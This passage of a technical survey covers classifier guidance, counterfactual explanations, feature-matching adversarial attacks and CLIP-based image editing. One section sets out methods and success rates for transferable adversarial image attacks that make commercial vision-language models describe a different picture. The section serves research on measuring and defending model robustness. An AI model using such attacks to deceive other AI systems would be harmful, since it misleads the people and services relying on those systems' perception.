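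The held-out figures could be too high, because all the models learned from ImageNet and may share predictive patterns that people cannot see. ConvNeXt and Swin, for example, accepted each other's pictures more often than AlexNet did. Classification errors can also make the figures too low. The robust helper accepted only 28% to 36% of the pictures it had helped AlexNet, UNet, ConvNeXt and Swin make, but it correctly labels only 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. These biases affect the exact percentages more than the contrast between 98% and 10%.

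### Why robust training changes what the score rewards

Ordinary training minimises a classifier's average loss on its training pictures. Robust training minimises the loss after the worst change $\delta$ that a budget $\Delta$ allows:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_\phi(x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

A faint pattern that an attacker can erase or reverse within the budget no longer lowers this loss, so the classifier has to rely on larger features. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) generated and edited images without a generative model, using only gradient steps that raised a robust classifier's score for a class. Starting from blurry random seeds, these steps produced recognisable pictures of ImageNet classes, even though the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate. They also gave horses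 stripes and turned rough sketches into detailed animals.

The resulting pictures had an Inception Score of 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, the leading generator of the time, but a far worse FID, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues attribute the high Inception Score to their pictures still being essentially adversarial examples, which other classifiers also label confidently. Real ImageNet photographs scored 331.9 in the same test, well below the 421 of strongly guided pictures in Ho and Salimans's experiment. The two set-ups differ, but scoring higher than real photographs is hardly evidence of greater realism.

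Robust training also does not prevent a classifier from relying on the wrong visible cue. One of the robust classifiers that Santurkar and colleagues trained to tell horses from zebras relied on the background, so raising its zebra score did not meaningfully turn a horse into a zebra. They recommend harder datasets, in which the background alone is not enough to classify the images.

*Perceptually aligned gradients* are gradients that highlight features people can recognise. Ordinary training gives no reason to expect them. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) repeats a proof that one can alter a classifier's gradients arbitrarily without changing its loss or accuracy. A classifier can therefore label photographs very accurately even if its gradients are useless for guiding changes to them.

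Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explain the effect of robust training by geometry. Natural images fill only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. At any photograph, one can split a small change into a part along the surface, which keeps the picture natural, and a part that leaves it. The gradient splits in the same way, into $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$ and $\nabla^{\text{off}} f$. A score is *off-manifold robust* if changes $u_{\text{off}}$ that leave the surface account for little of its response to random noise $u$, and its gradient is aligned with the surface if little of the gradient points away from it:

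$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u_{\text{off}}) - f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + u) - f(x)]^2} \leq \rho \qquad\qquad \frac{\lVert \nabla^{\text{off}} f(x) \rVert^2}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^2} \leq \rho$$

For very small noise, the two conditions are identical. The change in the score is then approximately the dot product of the gradient and the noise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$ for the full noise and $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla^{\text{off}} f \rVert^2$ for the part that leaves the surface. The factor $\sigma^2$ cancels, so the left-hand ratio becomes the right-hand one.

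Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction equally, yet it favours gradients that lie along the surface. Srinivas and colleagues consider a simple version that adds a penalty $\lambda \lVert \nabla f \rVert^2$ to the loss. Real photographs differ along the surface, so a classifier needs some gradient there to tell them apart, and shrinking it reduces accuracy. Gradient that points off the surface doesn't help classify real photographs, so training can remove it without reducing accuracy on them.

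Their measurements on CIFAR-10 fit this account. Ordinary networks responded more to random changes off the estimated surface than to changes along it. Moderate robust training reduced only the response to changes off the surface, and the gradients came to resemble those of a diffusion model trained on the same kind of data. But stronger robust training also reduced sensitivity along the surface, and accuracy and alignment declined with it.

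Srinivas and colleagues concede that their argument about training is not a rigorous proof. They also measured alignment with LPIPS against a diffusion model's gradient, which compares one proxy with another. In their theory, the gradient of the best possible classifier lies only on parts of the picture that carry information about the label. In the case of the horses and zebras, if zebras always stand on savannah, the grass is such a part, so even a perfectly aligned gradient will change it.

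### Repairs for ordinary classifiers

Replacing the classifier with a robust one is no help to somebody who needs to explain the classifier already in use, and robust classifiers are usually less accurate. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore borrow a robust model's gradient and keep it close to the original. Their method, DVCE, is the source of the helper in Väth and colleagues' experiments. Let $v$ be the gradient of the classifier to explain and $w$ the gradient of the robust one. If the angle between them is at most 30°, DVCE follows $w$. Otherwise it projects $w$ onto the edge of a 30° cone around $v$, in the direction

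$$u = \cos 30^\circ \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} + \sin 30^\circ \frac{w_\perp}{\lVert w_\perp \rVert}$$

where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ at right angles to $v$. For a small step along $u$, the original classifier's log-probability rises cos 30°, or about 0.87, times as fast as it would along its own gradient. In exchange for 13% of the climb, the step gains a sideways component half as long as itself, and that component comes entirely from the robust model. A further term keeps the picture close to the photograph.

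In one of the paper's examples, guidance from a Swin classifier alone raised a ladybird photograph's "weevil" confidence to 99% with hardly any visible change. With the cone, the confidence was the same, but the picture showed a weevil. In a user study, 20 participants found meaningful changes in 62.0% of DVCE's pictures, against 48.4% for a method that searches pixel space directly and 38.7% for an earlier diffusion method. However, that study used a robust classifier throughout, so it did not test the cone. The table above gives better evidence, since removing the cone cut held-out agreement for AlexNet from about 40% to below 10%.

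Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, use no second classifier. Their method, ACE, runs an ordinary attack through a filter:

$$\min_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F_\tau(x'),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x', x)$$

Here $y'$ is the target class, $d$ measures the distance from the original photograph $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss. The filter $F_\tau$ adds a little noise to the altered picture $x'$ and then removes it with a diffusion model, typically over 5 steps of a 50-step schedule. This tends to erase faint high-frequency patterns, so the attack can lower the loss only through changes that survive the filter. ACE then marks the regions that changed most and restores the rest of the photograph by inpainting. Without this stage, an attempt to add a smile could also alter the hair.

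ACE changed the classifier's label in at least 95% of cases on faces and traffic scenes. On pairs of ImageNet classes, the rate ranged from 47% for zebras and sorrel horses to 97% for two breeds of cat. Jeanneret and colleagues attribute the lower rates to ImageNet's complexity, since the classifier also uses the context around an animal. All these rates are based on labels from the classifier being explained, so they measure only how often ACE met its proxy objective.

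A less demanding repair is to steady the gradient. *GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the four researchers behind the 92,400 pictures, compared guidance directions from one denoising step to the next. It found that a classifier trained on noisy pictures kept pushing in much the same direction, while an ordinary one pushed in nearly unrelated directions. Combining the clean-picture estimate with Adam, an optimisation method that averages gradients over successive steps, raised the share of pictures that the ordinary classifier accepted from 15.63% to 85.94%. It also lowered the FID from 126.5 to 24.3, slightly better than the noise-trained classifier's 26.6. Averaging alone brought no improvement, because it steadies the gradient without making its direction meaningful.

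The result is less general than it looks from the numbers, because the dataset contained only four cartoon-like sports balls on a white background and the diffusion model had learned to draw little else. On ImageNet, Väth and colleagues had already used the clean-picture estimate without the cone, and held-out models still did not accept most of the pictures made with ordinary classifiers. When Väth and colleagues applied both fixes to the noise-trained classifier, the share of pictures it accepted fell from 96.88% to 78.13%.

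Kawar and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures with both ordinary noise and adversarial changes. Using it to guide a diffusion model on ImageNet improved the FID from 2.97 to 2.85, and people in a survey preferred the resulting pictures. The diffusion model already received the class label, which may be one reason the gain in FID was so small.

### Does the picture still explain the classifier?

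A picture with clear leopard spots is easier to understand than one with a faint pattern, but the spots may have come from the helper model. A viewer would then credit the classifier being explained with what the helper model learned. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) make this objection to DVCE in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*.

Väth and colleagues made pictures to explain a classifier with random weights. The classifier assigned none of them to the target class, but held-out models assigned 14% to 23% of them to that class. When the researchers removed the robust helper, the figure fell to between 0% and 4%. So the helper can put the target class in a picture even when the classifier being explained has learned nothing about it.

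Väth and colleagues propose discarding any picture that the explained classifier does not accept. This would remove every picture made for the untrained network, but it is less informative for a trained one. A picture can contain both visible spots from the robust model and a faint pattern from the classifier's own gradient, and the classifier's acceptance does not show which of them changed the label. For ConvNeXt, adding the robust model's gradient raised held-out agreement from 5–20% to 36–54%, so much of what made the pictures convincing depended on that gradient.

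The unconvincing pictures are arguably the more faithful explanations. Väth and colleagues argue that low held-out agreement is not the method's fault if the classifier responds to features that have little to do with the class. A user who sees the label change while the picture still shows a cheetah learns that the classifier deserves less trust. But the user learns little about which visible features the classifier uses to label ordinary photographs, which is usually what they wanted to know.

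The generator can also supply meaning, and how much depends on the information it has about the target class. DVCE uses a diffusion model trained without class labels so that the target class's features do not come from the generator. ACE's filter receives only the image. ECED, by Luu and colleagues, drops the robust classifier but relies more on the generator. It computes a heatmap of the regions that matter for the original label, allows changes only there, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero everywhere else. Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, then repaints those regions using a prompt for the target class.

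On the three pairs of ImageNet classes, ECED changed the label in 98% to 100% of cases, compared with 47% to 97% for ACE. But the prompt already specifies a cheetah, so the generator could draw one with little help from the classifier. Luu and colleagues checked a few of their pictures with a second heatmap, which showed that the classifier attended to the altered features. The heatmap does not show whether the classifier's gradient or the prompt produced those features. Running ECED with an untrained classifier, as Väth and colleagues did with DVCE, would separate the two effects.

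Real photographs answer the objection most directly. Many of ACE's counterfactuals for the label "old" showed a frown, and those for "smiling" showed high cheekbones and red cheeks. Jeanneret and colleagues photographed a person before and after frowning, in the same surroundings, and the classifier's label changed from young to old. It also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling, and red make-up on the cheeks made it more confident. The diffusion model didn't produce these photographs, so the classifier itself must respond to the cues seen in the counterfactuals. The test covered only a handful of photographs and two facial attributes, but anyone can repeat it for any cue that a person can act out or paint on.

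### Adversarial examples made of visible features

Some adversarial examples don't depend on an invisible pattern. A *natural adversarial example* is an unaltered photograph that a classifier gets wrong, often because it contains something typical of another class. A classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may fail on a shark lying on sand. Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to generate pictures of this kind. Their aim is almost the reverse of a counterfactual's, because the picture should gain visible elements of a second class while people still see the first.

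NatADiff first makes it harder to raise the classifier's score through invisible pixel patterns, then encourages visible changes. It applies several transformations, such as crops and rotations, to the estimated clean picture, averages the classifier's raw scores over the results, and follows the gradient of that average. This mostly cancels out patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, but not visible objects, which are still recognizable after a small rotation. This step alone did not produce natural adversarial examples, so Collins and colleagues also steer Stable Diffusion towards a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger", with a weight of 0.2.

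One NatADiff experiment used the gradients of a ResNet-50 and targeted the class whose name was closest in meaning to that of the true class. Of the pictures made with plain guidance, 99.9% fooled ResNet-50, but only 42.5% fooled Inception v3 and 29.7% fooled ViT-H, a large transformer. NatADiff's rates were 99.3%, 68.3% and 45.3%. Pictures with visible features of another class thus transferred between models much better than those made with plain guidance.

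Part of that transfer may have other causes. For plain guidance towards random targets, between 26% and 40% of the pictures fooled models that had not supplied the gradients, and the rate hardly depended on which model had supplied them. This suggests classifiers often mislabel Stable Diffusion's pictures even without an attack. The pictures that transferred best on average, at 73.2%, came from attacks on ViT-H with random targets, but Collins and colleagues say image artefacts inflated this figure.

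The success rate also counts every picture that a model labels as something other than the intended true class. If a picture made with the prompt "banana and burger" shows a banana beside a burger, the label "banana" is hardly a mistake. Other models would give the same label, so high transfer could mean that the attack exploited a shared weakness or that the picture does show the other class. Held-out classifiers would agree in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a judgment of what the picture shows.

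## When do matching features carry over what an image shows?

When an image is altered to match another image's features, whether it also takes on that image's content depends mainly on how the network that computes the features was trained and, if a different model describes the image, on what the two models have in common. A class score is a single number, so it is not very surprising that an optimiser can raise it without drawing the object. Features are a fuller description, often thousands of numbers long, so one might expect two images to match on all of them only if they show much the same thing. The feature-matching attack described earlier tests this expectation by altering a source image, within a perturbation budget, until its features resemble those of a guide image.

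### The guide's features in the source's picture

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, matched features in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the same generation as AlexNet. They let each pixel value change by at most 10 of 255 brightness steps. The altered photographs looked almost the same as before, and the researchers found none in which a person could see the guide. They measured the match by the share of the original feature distance that remained:

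$$r = \frac{\lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2}{\lVert \phi_k(I_s) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2}$$

Here $\phi_k$ gives the activations at layer $k$, and $I$, $I_s$ and $I_g$ are the altered image, the source and the guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress towards the guide, and a ratio of 0 means a perfect match. If the ratio is below 0.5, the altered image is closer to the guide than to its own source. The ratio averaged 0.12 in a late layer of 4,096 numbers, compared with 0.66 in an early layer of 186,624 numbers. When the researchers reconstructed images from the activations, those from early layers resembled the source and those from late layers resembled the guide.

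The late-layer match was close by other measures too. CaffeNet gave 95 of 100 altered images the guide's label and none the source's, although the objective doesn't use labels. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space. Images optimised only for a wrong label did not resemble natural images in feature space in this way. A feature-based check for unusual inputs would therefore have little evidence for flagging the altered images.

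Many small linear effects added together explain less here than they do for class scores. When Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image, the ratio never fell below about 0.8. With the real network and a somewhat larger budget, it fell to 0.5 even in the early layer. The optimiser evidently relies on the network's nonlinear response to changes in the image.

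The researchers also repeated the matching on a CaffeNet with random weights. In the late layer, one kind of random network gave an average ratio of 0.12, the same as the trained network. A random network has learned nothing about dogs or cars, so a small feature distance alone cannot be evidence that two pictures share content. The method worked less well on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, and for some of these the researchers had to raise the budget so far that traces of the guide became visible.

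### Robust features bring the picture with them

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied the same objective to two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with robust training. They matched features at the last layer before the class scores and at first set no limit on how much the image could change. With the ordinary network, the result still tended to look like the source. With the robust network, the result resembled the target in its main visual features, whichever source they started from. This also worked from random noise and for targets from classes that were absent from the training data.

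Engstrom and colleagues then limited how much the optimiser could change the source image overall. With small changes, it could match the target's features closely in the ordinary network but not in the robust one. The robust network allowed a close match only when the limit was far larger than the changes used in its training. Robust training directly stabilises a network only against changes up to the size used in training, so a close match could have become possible just beyond that size, but it did not. Under a tight limit, the match in the robust network was poor, yet the altered images already showed some recognisable visual features of the target.

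For the robust network, then, the optimiser could not reduce the feature distance much without changing what the picture showed. The evidence for the resemblance is a set of example pictures, not a count of how often people recognised the target. It also covers only the images that the optimiser happens to find. Other images with the same features might still look quite different, as they do in classifiers with excessive invariance.

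### Removing the source without supplying a target

An attack can destroy the evidence for what a picture shows and put nothing in its place. Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, separated the two effects by ranking all of a classifier's labels from most to least probable, before and after an attack. The *new label's old rank* is the place that the winning label held before the attack, so a high number means that the label is unrelated to the original picture. The *old label's new rank* is the place to which the original label has fallen, and a high number means that little evidence for it remains. These are the averages for ResNet-152, which has 1,000 labels:

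| Objective of the attack | Pictures mislabelled | New label's old rank | Old label's new rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the current label less probable | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| Make the least probable label more probable | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| Disrupt the features in every layer | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |

The attack in the top row caused the largest share of pictures to be mislabelled, which is the usual measure of success. But it mostly changed labels to ones that were already plausible, such as from hound to terrier. The attack in the middle row produced unrelated labels and left the original label ranked around 90th out of 1,000. Ganeshan and colleagues designed the attack in the bottom row, which has no target. It weakens the activations that were strong for the original picture and strengthens the weak ones.

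They then gave altered pictures to a captioning program built on a further-trained copy of the attacked network. CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, was 103.2 for unaltered pictures and between 47 and 49 after three attacks on class scores, so the captions still conveyed much of the original content even though the classifier's label was wrong. After the attack on features, CIDEr fell to 4.9, close to the 2.8 for pure noise. That attack suppressed almost all of the original content without conveying any other content in its place.

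### Why a match on one network may not reach another

In a vision-language model, an image encoder computes the features that a language model takes as input. Companies do not publish the encoders of their commercial models, so attackers usually match features on open encoders such as CLIP, called surrogates, and hope that the effect transfers.

A linear sketch shows how much can get lost. Let $g$ be the gradient of the similarity to the target on the surrogate, and $h$ the same gradient on the attacked model. As with a class score, the best perturbation for the surrogate within a budget of $\epsilon$ per pixel value is $\epsilon\,\text{sign}(g)$. If all entries of $h$ have the same size and a share $q$ of them agree in sign with $g$, the similarity on the attacked model changes by

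$$\epsilon \sum_i h_i\, \text{sign}(g_i) = (2q - 1)\, \epsilon \sum_i |h_i|$$

With $q$ at 0.6, the attacked model moves a fifth as far towards the target as it could have, and with $q$ at 0.5 it does not move at all. The surrogate's similarity is the same in both cases, so it does not show how far the attacked model moved. This linear analysis only roughly describes feature matching, but early measurements are consistent with it. Sabour and colleagues tried altered images on classifiers other than the one they had optimised for. On average, these classifiers mislabelled 54% of the images, but usually not with the guide's label, so the alterations disrupted classification more often than they carried over the guide's content.

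Matching several surrogates at once helps, because a perturbation then cannot depend on the quirks of a single network. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks using one CLIP encoder with attacks using three. Against GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded on 6% of images with one encoder and 44.5% with three. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 23% and 76.8%. Variants of these models that reason at length before answering were about as vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the damage occurs in perception, before reasoning starts.

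Another loss comes from the choice of features. Many attacks match a single embedding that summarises the whole image, and two images can agree on a summary while differing in detail. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) also matches groups of local features, which describe parts of the image. Without these local features, the attack's success rate fell from 81% to 76% on GPT-4o and from 16% to 12% on Claude 3.5. With 100 images per test, differences of this size could be partly chance. In the paper's larger comparison on 1,000 images, the full method reached 75.1% on GPT-4o, against 60.3% for the strongest earlier attack, but the two attacks differed in more than their use of local features.

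### How much of the target arrives

All these percentages depend on what counts as success. The *keyword matching rate* is the share of altered images for which the attacked model's description contains a required number of the target picture's keywords. Researchers typically use three keywords and report the rate for at least one, at least two and all three.

| Attacked model | At least one keyword | At least two | All three | Source |
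|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 76% | 27% | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 | 88% | 69% | 24% | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 | 37% | 23% | 5% | Jia and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 52% | 20% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83% | 64% | 21% | Yuan and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 76% | 28% | Yuan and colleagues |

The rate can only fall as the requirement gets stricter, but the fall is large. In every row, fewer than a third of the images that conveyed one keyword conveyed all three. A typical success therefore conveys the target's subject, or something near it, and loses much of the rest. The table does not show whether newer models are more or less vulnerable, because the two papers used different attacks and chose keywords differently. Jia and colleagues followed earlier work in which people had assigned the keywords, while Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o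 extract up to three nouns from a description of the target and accepted synonyms. Requiring all three keywords may be somewhat unfair when people chose them, since even a good description of the real target photograph might leave one out.

The other common test is the one in *Beyond Random Starts*, in which an AI judge rates how well the model's descriptions of the altered picture and the target agree. The attack succeeds if the rating, from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.3, and Jia and colleagues raised it to 0.5. Yuan and colleagues reported the results of their attack at four thresholds:

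| Attacked model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |

The same altered pictures have a success rate of 75% on GPT-5.4 with a threshold of 0.3, but 4% with a threshold of 0.9. Under the judge's instructions, ratings of 0.5 or higher are only for texts about the same subject, and ratings from 0.3 to 0.5 are for texts that are related but not highly similar. The 0.3 threshold therefore counts descriptions that may have missed the target's subject altogether. The 0.9 threshold requires almost the same meaning, which is more than most attackers need.

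Neither test checks whether the description still includes content from the source image. The keyword rate counts only the target's keywords, and the judge's instructions call for a high rating when one text only adds information that does not contradict the other. An attack can therefore pass either test even if the model describes the target's cat sitting beside the source's dog.

### Separate questions about source and target

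*SGHA-Attack* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often descriptions no longer fit the source and how often they fit the target. Its attack matches an image's features to those of several target pictures at several layers of the surrogate model. With a budget of 8 brightness steps, the attack misled GPT-4o about the source in 61% of cases and conveyed the target in 20%. At 16 steps, the rates were 97% and 79% on GPT-4o, but only 67% and 26% on Claude 3.5. An older attack, which matches the embedding of one target picture, misled GPT-4o in 14% of cases at 16 steps and never conveyed the target. Wang and colleagues attribute such results to overfitting, because the older attack uses only one picture and the surrogate's final layer.

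The two rates can rank attacks differently. On LLaVA-NeXT, an open model, an attack called Chain of Attack misled the model more often than the single-picture attack (60.3% vs. 49.9%) but conveyed the target less often (10.6% vs. 15.6%). Someone who compared only how often the model was wrong would have picked the attack that was worse at conveying the target.

In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) gave the attacks full access to the model under test, Qwen3-VL, so the attacks did not have to transfer from another model. For each of 469 pairs of photographs, they asked the model in separate conversations to name the main object in the altered picture, whether the target object was present, and whether the source object was present. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target, said it was present and said the source was absent.

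Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptation of PA-Attack, which originally pushes an image's features away from their starting values without aiming at any particular picture. They redirected it towards the features of a target photograph. As the budget grew from 1 to 16 brightness steps, the share of pictures for which the model denied the source rose from 0.4% to 30.9%. The model named the target in fewer than 1% of pictures at every budget, and complete replacement never occurred. On 128 pairs of videos, at the largest budget, it denied the source in 74.2% of cases and named the target in 3.9%. It confirmed the target in about a tenth of the photographs, but this is poor evidence that any of the target carried over, because it did so almost as often at the smallest budget, when it still recognised nearly every source.

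An attack on the model's text output had the opposite weakness. It optimised the image until the model answered one question with the target's name. The model then often confirmed the target, but it kept confirming the source as well. The rate of complete replacement levelled off at about 24%, however large the budget. The objective rewarded the target's name and included nothing about the source.

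Zhang and colleagues' attack matches the features at each position in the picture with those at the same position in the target, across everything the language model receives from the encoder. Moving a feature towards the target also moves it away from the source. With a budget of 4 steps, the model confirmed the target in 80.6% of pictures and named it in 54.2%. Complete replacement occurred in 38.2% at 4 steps and 72% at 16. Yuan and colleagues' transferred attack succeeded in 4% of cases at 4 steps, averaged over three commercial models. The models and criteria differ, but the gap suggests that much of the difficulty at small budgets comes from transfer.

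The adapted PA-Attack conveyed so little partly because it worked only on the encoder's final output. Qwen3-VL passes its language model one main set of features and three further sets from earlier layers. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their own attack to the main set, complete replacement fell from 38.2% to 12.6%. With only the three further sets it was 50.1%, higher than with all four. Even on the main set alone, their attack got the model to name the target in 22.2% of pictures, against 0.4% for the adapted one at the same budget. Both attacks match features position by position, so the matching itself cannot explain this gap, but they differ in how they weight features and search for the perturbation. The poor result is therefore specific to this adaptation and does not apply to feature matching in general.

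Results were similar on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, with 33.0% complete replacement at 4 steps. On a third, LLaVA-1.5, the optimisation did not converge within the allowed steps. A single AI judge graded all the answers, and the researchers did not check its grades against human ones. A version of Qwen3-VL also supplied the names of the source and target objects, which may favour words that the model uses readily.

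Many results fall between failure and complete replacement. At 4 steps, the model confirmed the target in another 42.4% of pictures but did not name it as the main object, did not deny the source, or both. In one video test, the source was a film scene and the target showed someone peeling potatoes. The model described a person peeling something with a knife, but placed the action outdoors with the woman and the watermark from the film. Asked for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appeared in neither video. Even after a complete replacement, the model's description can include details from the source. After an attack that turned a dog into a cat by all three criteria, the model described a tabby lying on the sunlit stone steps where the dog had been.

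## Why do edits guided by image-text similarity miss what the text asks for?

A CLIP score depends on a picture only through its embedding, and a faint pattern can move the embedding towards a text as far as a real change of content can. Early text-guided editors nevertheless optimised the score directly. The best known, StyleCLIP (2021), works with StyleGAN, a generator that draws faces or other pictures of one kind from a list of numbers called a latent code. StyleCLIP changes this code to lower what Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021), in *StyleGAN-NADA*, call the *global CLIP loss*:

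$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{global}} = 1 - \cos\big(E_I(I_{\text{edit}}),\, E_T(t_{\text{target}})\big)$$

Here $E_I$ and $E_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks, so the loss is one minus the CLIP score. This loss does not include the original photograph, so editing methods add terms that keep the result close to it, for example by comparing the faces in the two images with a face-recognition network. These terms favour small changes, so a barely visible pattern that raises the CLIP score can give a lower total loss than the requested edit.

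In their first case study, Liu and colleagues took a natural photograph and moved every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises its CLIP score for a given text. The new picture looked almost identical to the original but scored much higher.

In the second case study, an attempt to turn a dog into a cat failed. The optimiser could change only the latent code of BigGAN, not individual pixels. BigGAN had learned to draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it could have produced a cat. When Liu and colleagues optimised a more robust version of the CLIP score, the dog turned into a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose by about as much as it had in the failed attempt, which left the dog unchanged, so no threshold on that score could have separated the two results.

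### One image for ten titles

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single picture that would match many texts at once. They chose the titles of ten famous artworks, such as the Mona Lisa and Guernica, together with the artists' names. They then maximised the picture's lowest score across the ten titles $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$:

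$$\max_x\ \min_k\ s(c_k, x)$$

| Picture | CLIP scores across the ten titles |
|---|---|
| The artwork with that title | 0.27–0.33 |
| The other nine artworks | 0.03–0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.12–0.18 |
| Optimised from random noise, using gradients | 0.54–0.55 |
| Optimised from an existing picture, at most 15 brightness steps per value | 0.45–0.49 |
| Optimised without gradients, in a compressed latent space | 0.32–0.38 |

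The best optimised picture scores at least 0.2 higher on every title than the artwork itself, but people cannot recognise anything in it. The version that started from an existing picture still resembles that picture, with some unnatural patterns on top. It needed fairly large changes, since changes of 10 steps or fewer gave poor results.

Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to the *modality gap*. CLIP's training leaves image embeddings and text embeddings in separate regions of their shared space, so a well-matched photograph and caption typically score about 0.3, although the maximum is 1. A short calculation shows how much room this leaves. Take $n$ text embeddings of length 1, any two of which have cosine $c$, and an image embedding that points along their sum. Its cosine with each text is

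$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

For ten unrelated texts, $c$ is 0 and the result is 0.32, which already matches the score of the real artworks. If $c$ is 0.2, the result is 0.53. An image whose embedding is a compromise between ten titles can therefore score higher than a faithful picture of any one of them. Ordinary pictures do not have such embeddings, but an optimiser that isn't restricted to natural images can find pictures that do.

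The effect extends beyond famous paintings. Freiberger and colleagues optimised one picture for 25 ImageNet classes, and it outscored 99.92% of the real validation photographs of those classes on their own labels. It also outscored 87.3% of photographs in the other 975 classes, probably because many ImageNet classes are related. BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same general type, had the same weakness.

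To test their explanation, the researchers shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other by a quarter of the gap between their averages. The picture made for the original model then outscored only 3.2% of the photographs. A new picture, optimised against the shifted model, outscored 63.2%. The gap therefore explains part of the weakness, but much of the weakness remains after narrowing the gap this way.

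### Visible changes in the wrong place

When asked for "a person with purple hair", StyleCLIP coloured a person's shirt and the background purple. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) attributes this to CLIP compressing a whole sentence into one number. The score can rise because of a few words, here "purple", while the rest of the request contributes little. *Towards Counterfactual Image Manipulation via CLIP* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem with "green lipstick", where the optimiser can turn the hair green and then get stuck because any small step from there lowers the score.

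Paiss and colleagues added a loss term that measures and raises each descriptive word's contribution to the score. In a study with 46 users, the average rating for how well the purple-hair edits matched the text rose from 1.17 to 2.29 out of 5. For "a man with a beard" it rose from 2.92 to 4.28. The study included only pictures for which the two methods gave different results, so StyleCLIP's ratings are not a fair estimate of its usual quality. Even with the extra term, most purple-hair edits remained unconvincing. The people also looked less like themselves, partly because any change to a picture reduces the resemblance.

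### Comparing changes instead of positions

Gal and colleagues wanted to retrain a whole image generator using only text, for instance so that a generator of dogs would produce cats. The global loss, which measures how closely each image matches the text, never produced meaningful results. When the optimiser can change the generator's weights, nothing keeps the output close to real images, and training adds pixel-level perturbations that raise the similarity score. The generator may also produce the same image for every latent code, because a single high-scoring image minimises the loss.

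Their remedy, the *directional CLIP loss*, compares the change in the picture with the change in the text:

$$\Delta T = E_T(t_{\text{target}}) - E_T(t_{\text{source}}), \qquad \Delta I = E_I(I_{\text{edit}}) - E_I(I_{\text{source}})$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{direction}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta I \cdot \Delta T}{\lVert \Delta I \rVert\, \lVert \Delta T \rVert}$$

With "dog" as the source text and "cat" as the target, $\Delta T$ points from "dog" to "cat" in the embedding space. A frozen copy of the generator produces the source picture, and the copy being trained produces the edited one from the same latent code. If every code led to the same cat, the directions from the various dogs to that cat would differ, so they could not all match $\Delta T$. An invisible pattern would also have to work for every dog the generator can produce, which is harder than finding one for a single dog. Subtracting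 the text embeddings also cancels whatever all text embeddings have in common, so moving a picture towards the region of texts, as the picture for the ten titles does, no longer lowers the loss.

Gal and colleagues support their choice of loss with example pictures. *CLIP-Guided StyleGAN Inversion for Text-Driven Real Image Editing* (2023) compares the losses quantitatively by training the same face editor once with each and using a separate classifier to check whether the requested attribute, such as blond hair or a moustache, appeared.

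| Loss | Requested attribute appears | CLIP score × pixel similarity to the original | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 25.4% | 0.221 | 83.4 |
| Directional | 61.4% | 0.221 | 97.2 |

Judged by the third column alone, the two editors would seem equal. The editor that made the requested change more often had a worse FID than the one using the global loss, meaning its pictures looked less like real photographs by that measure.

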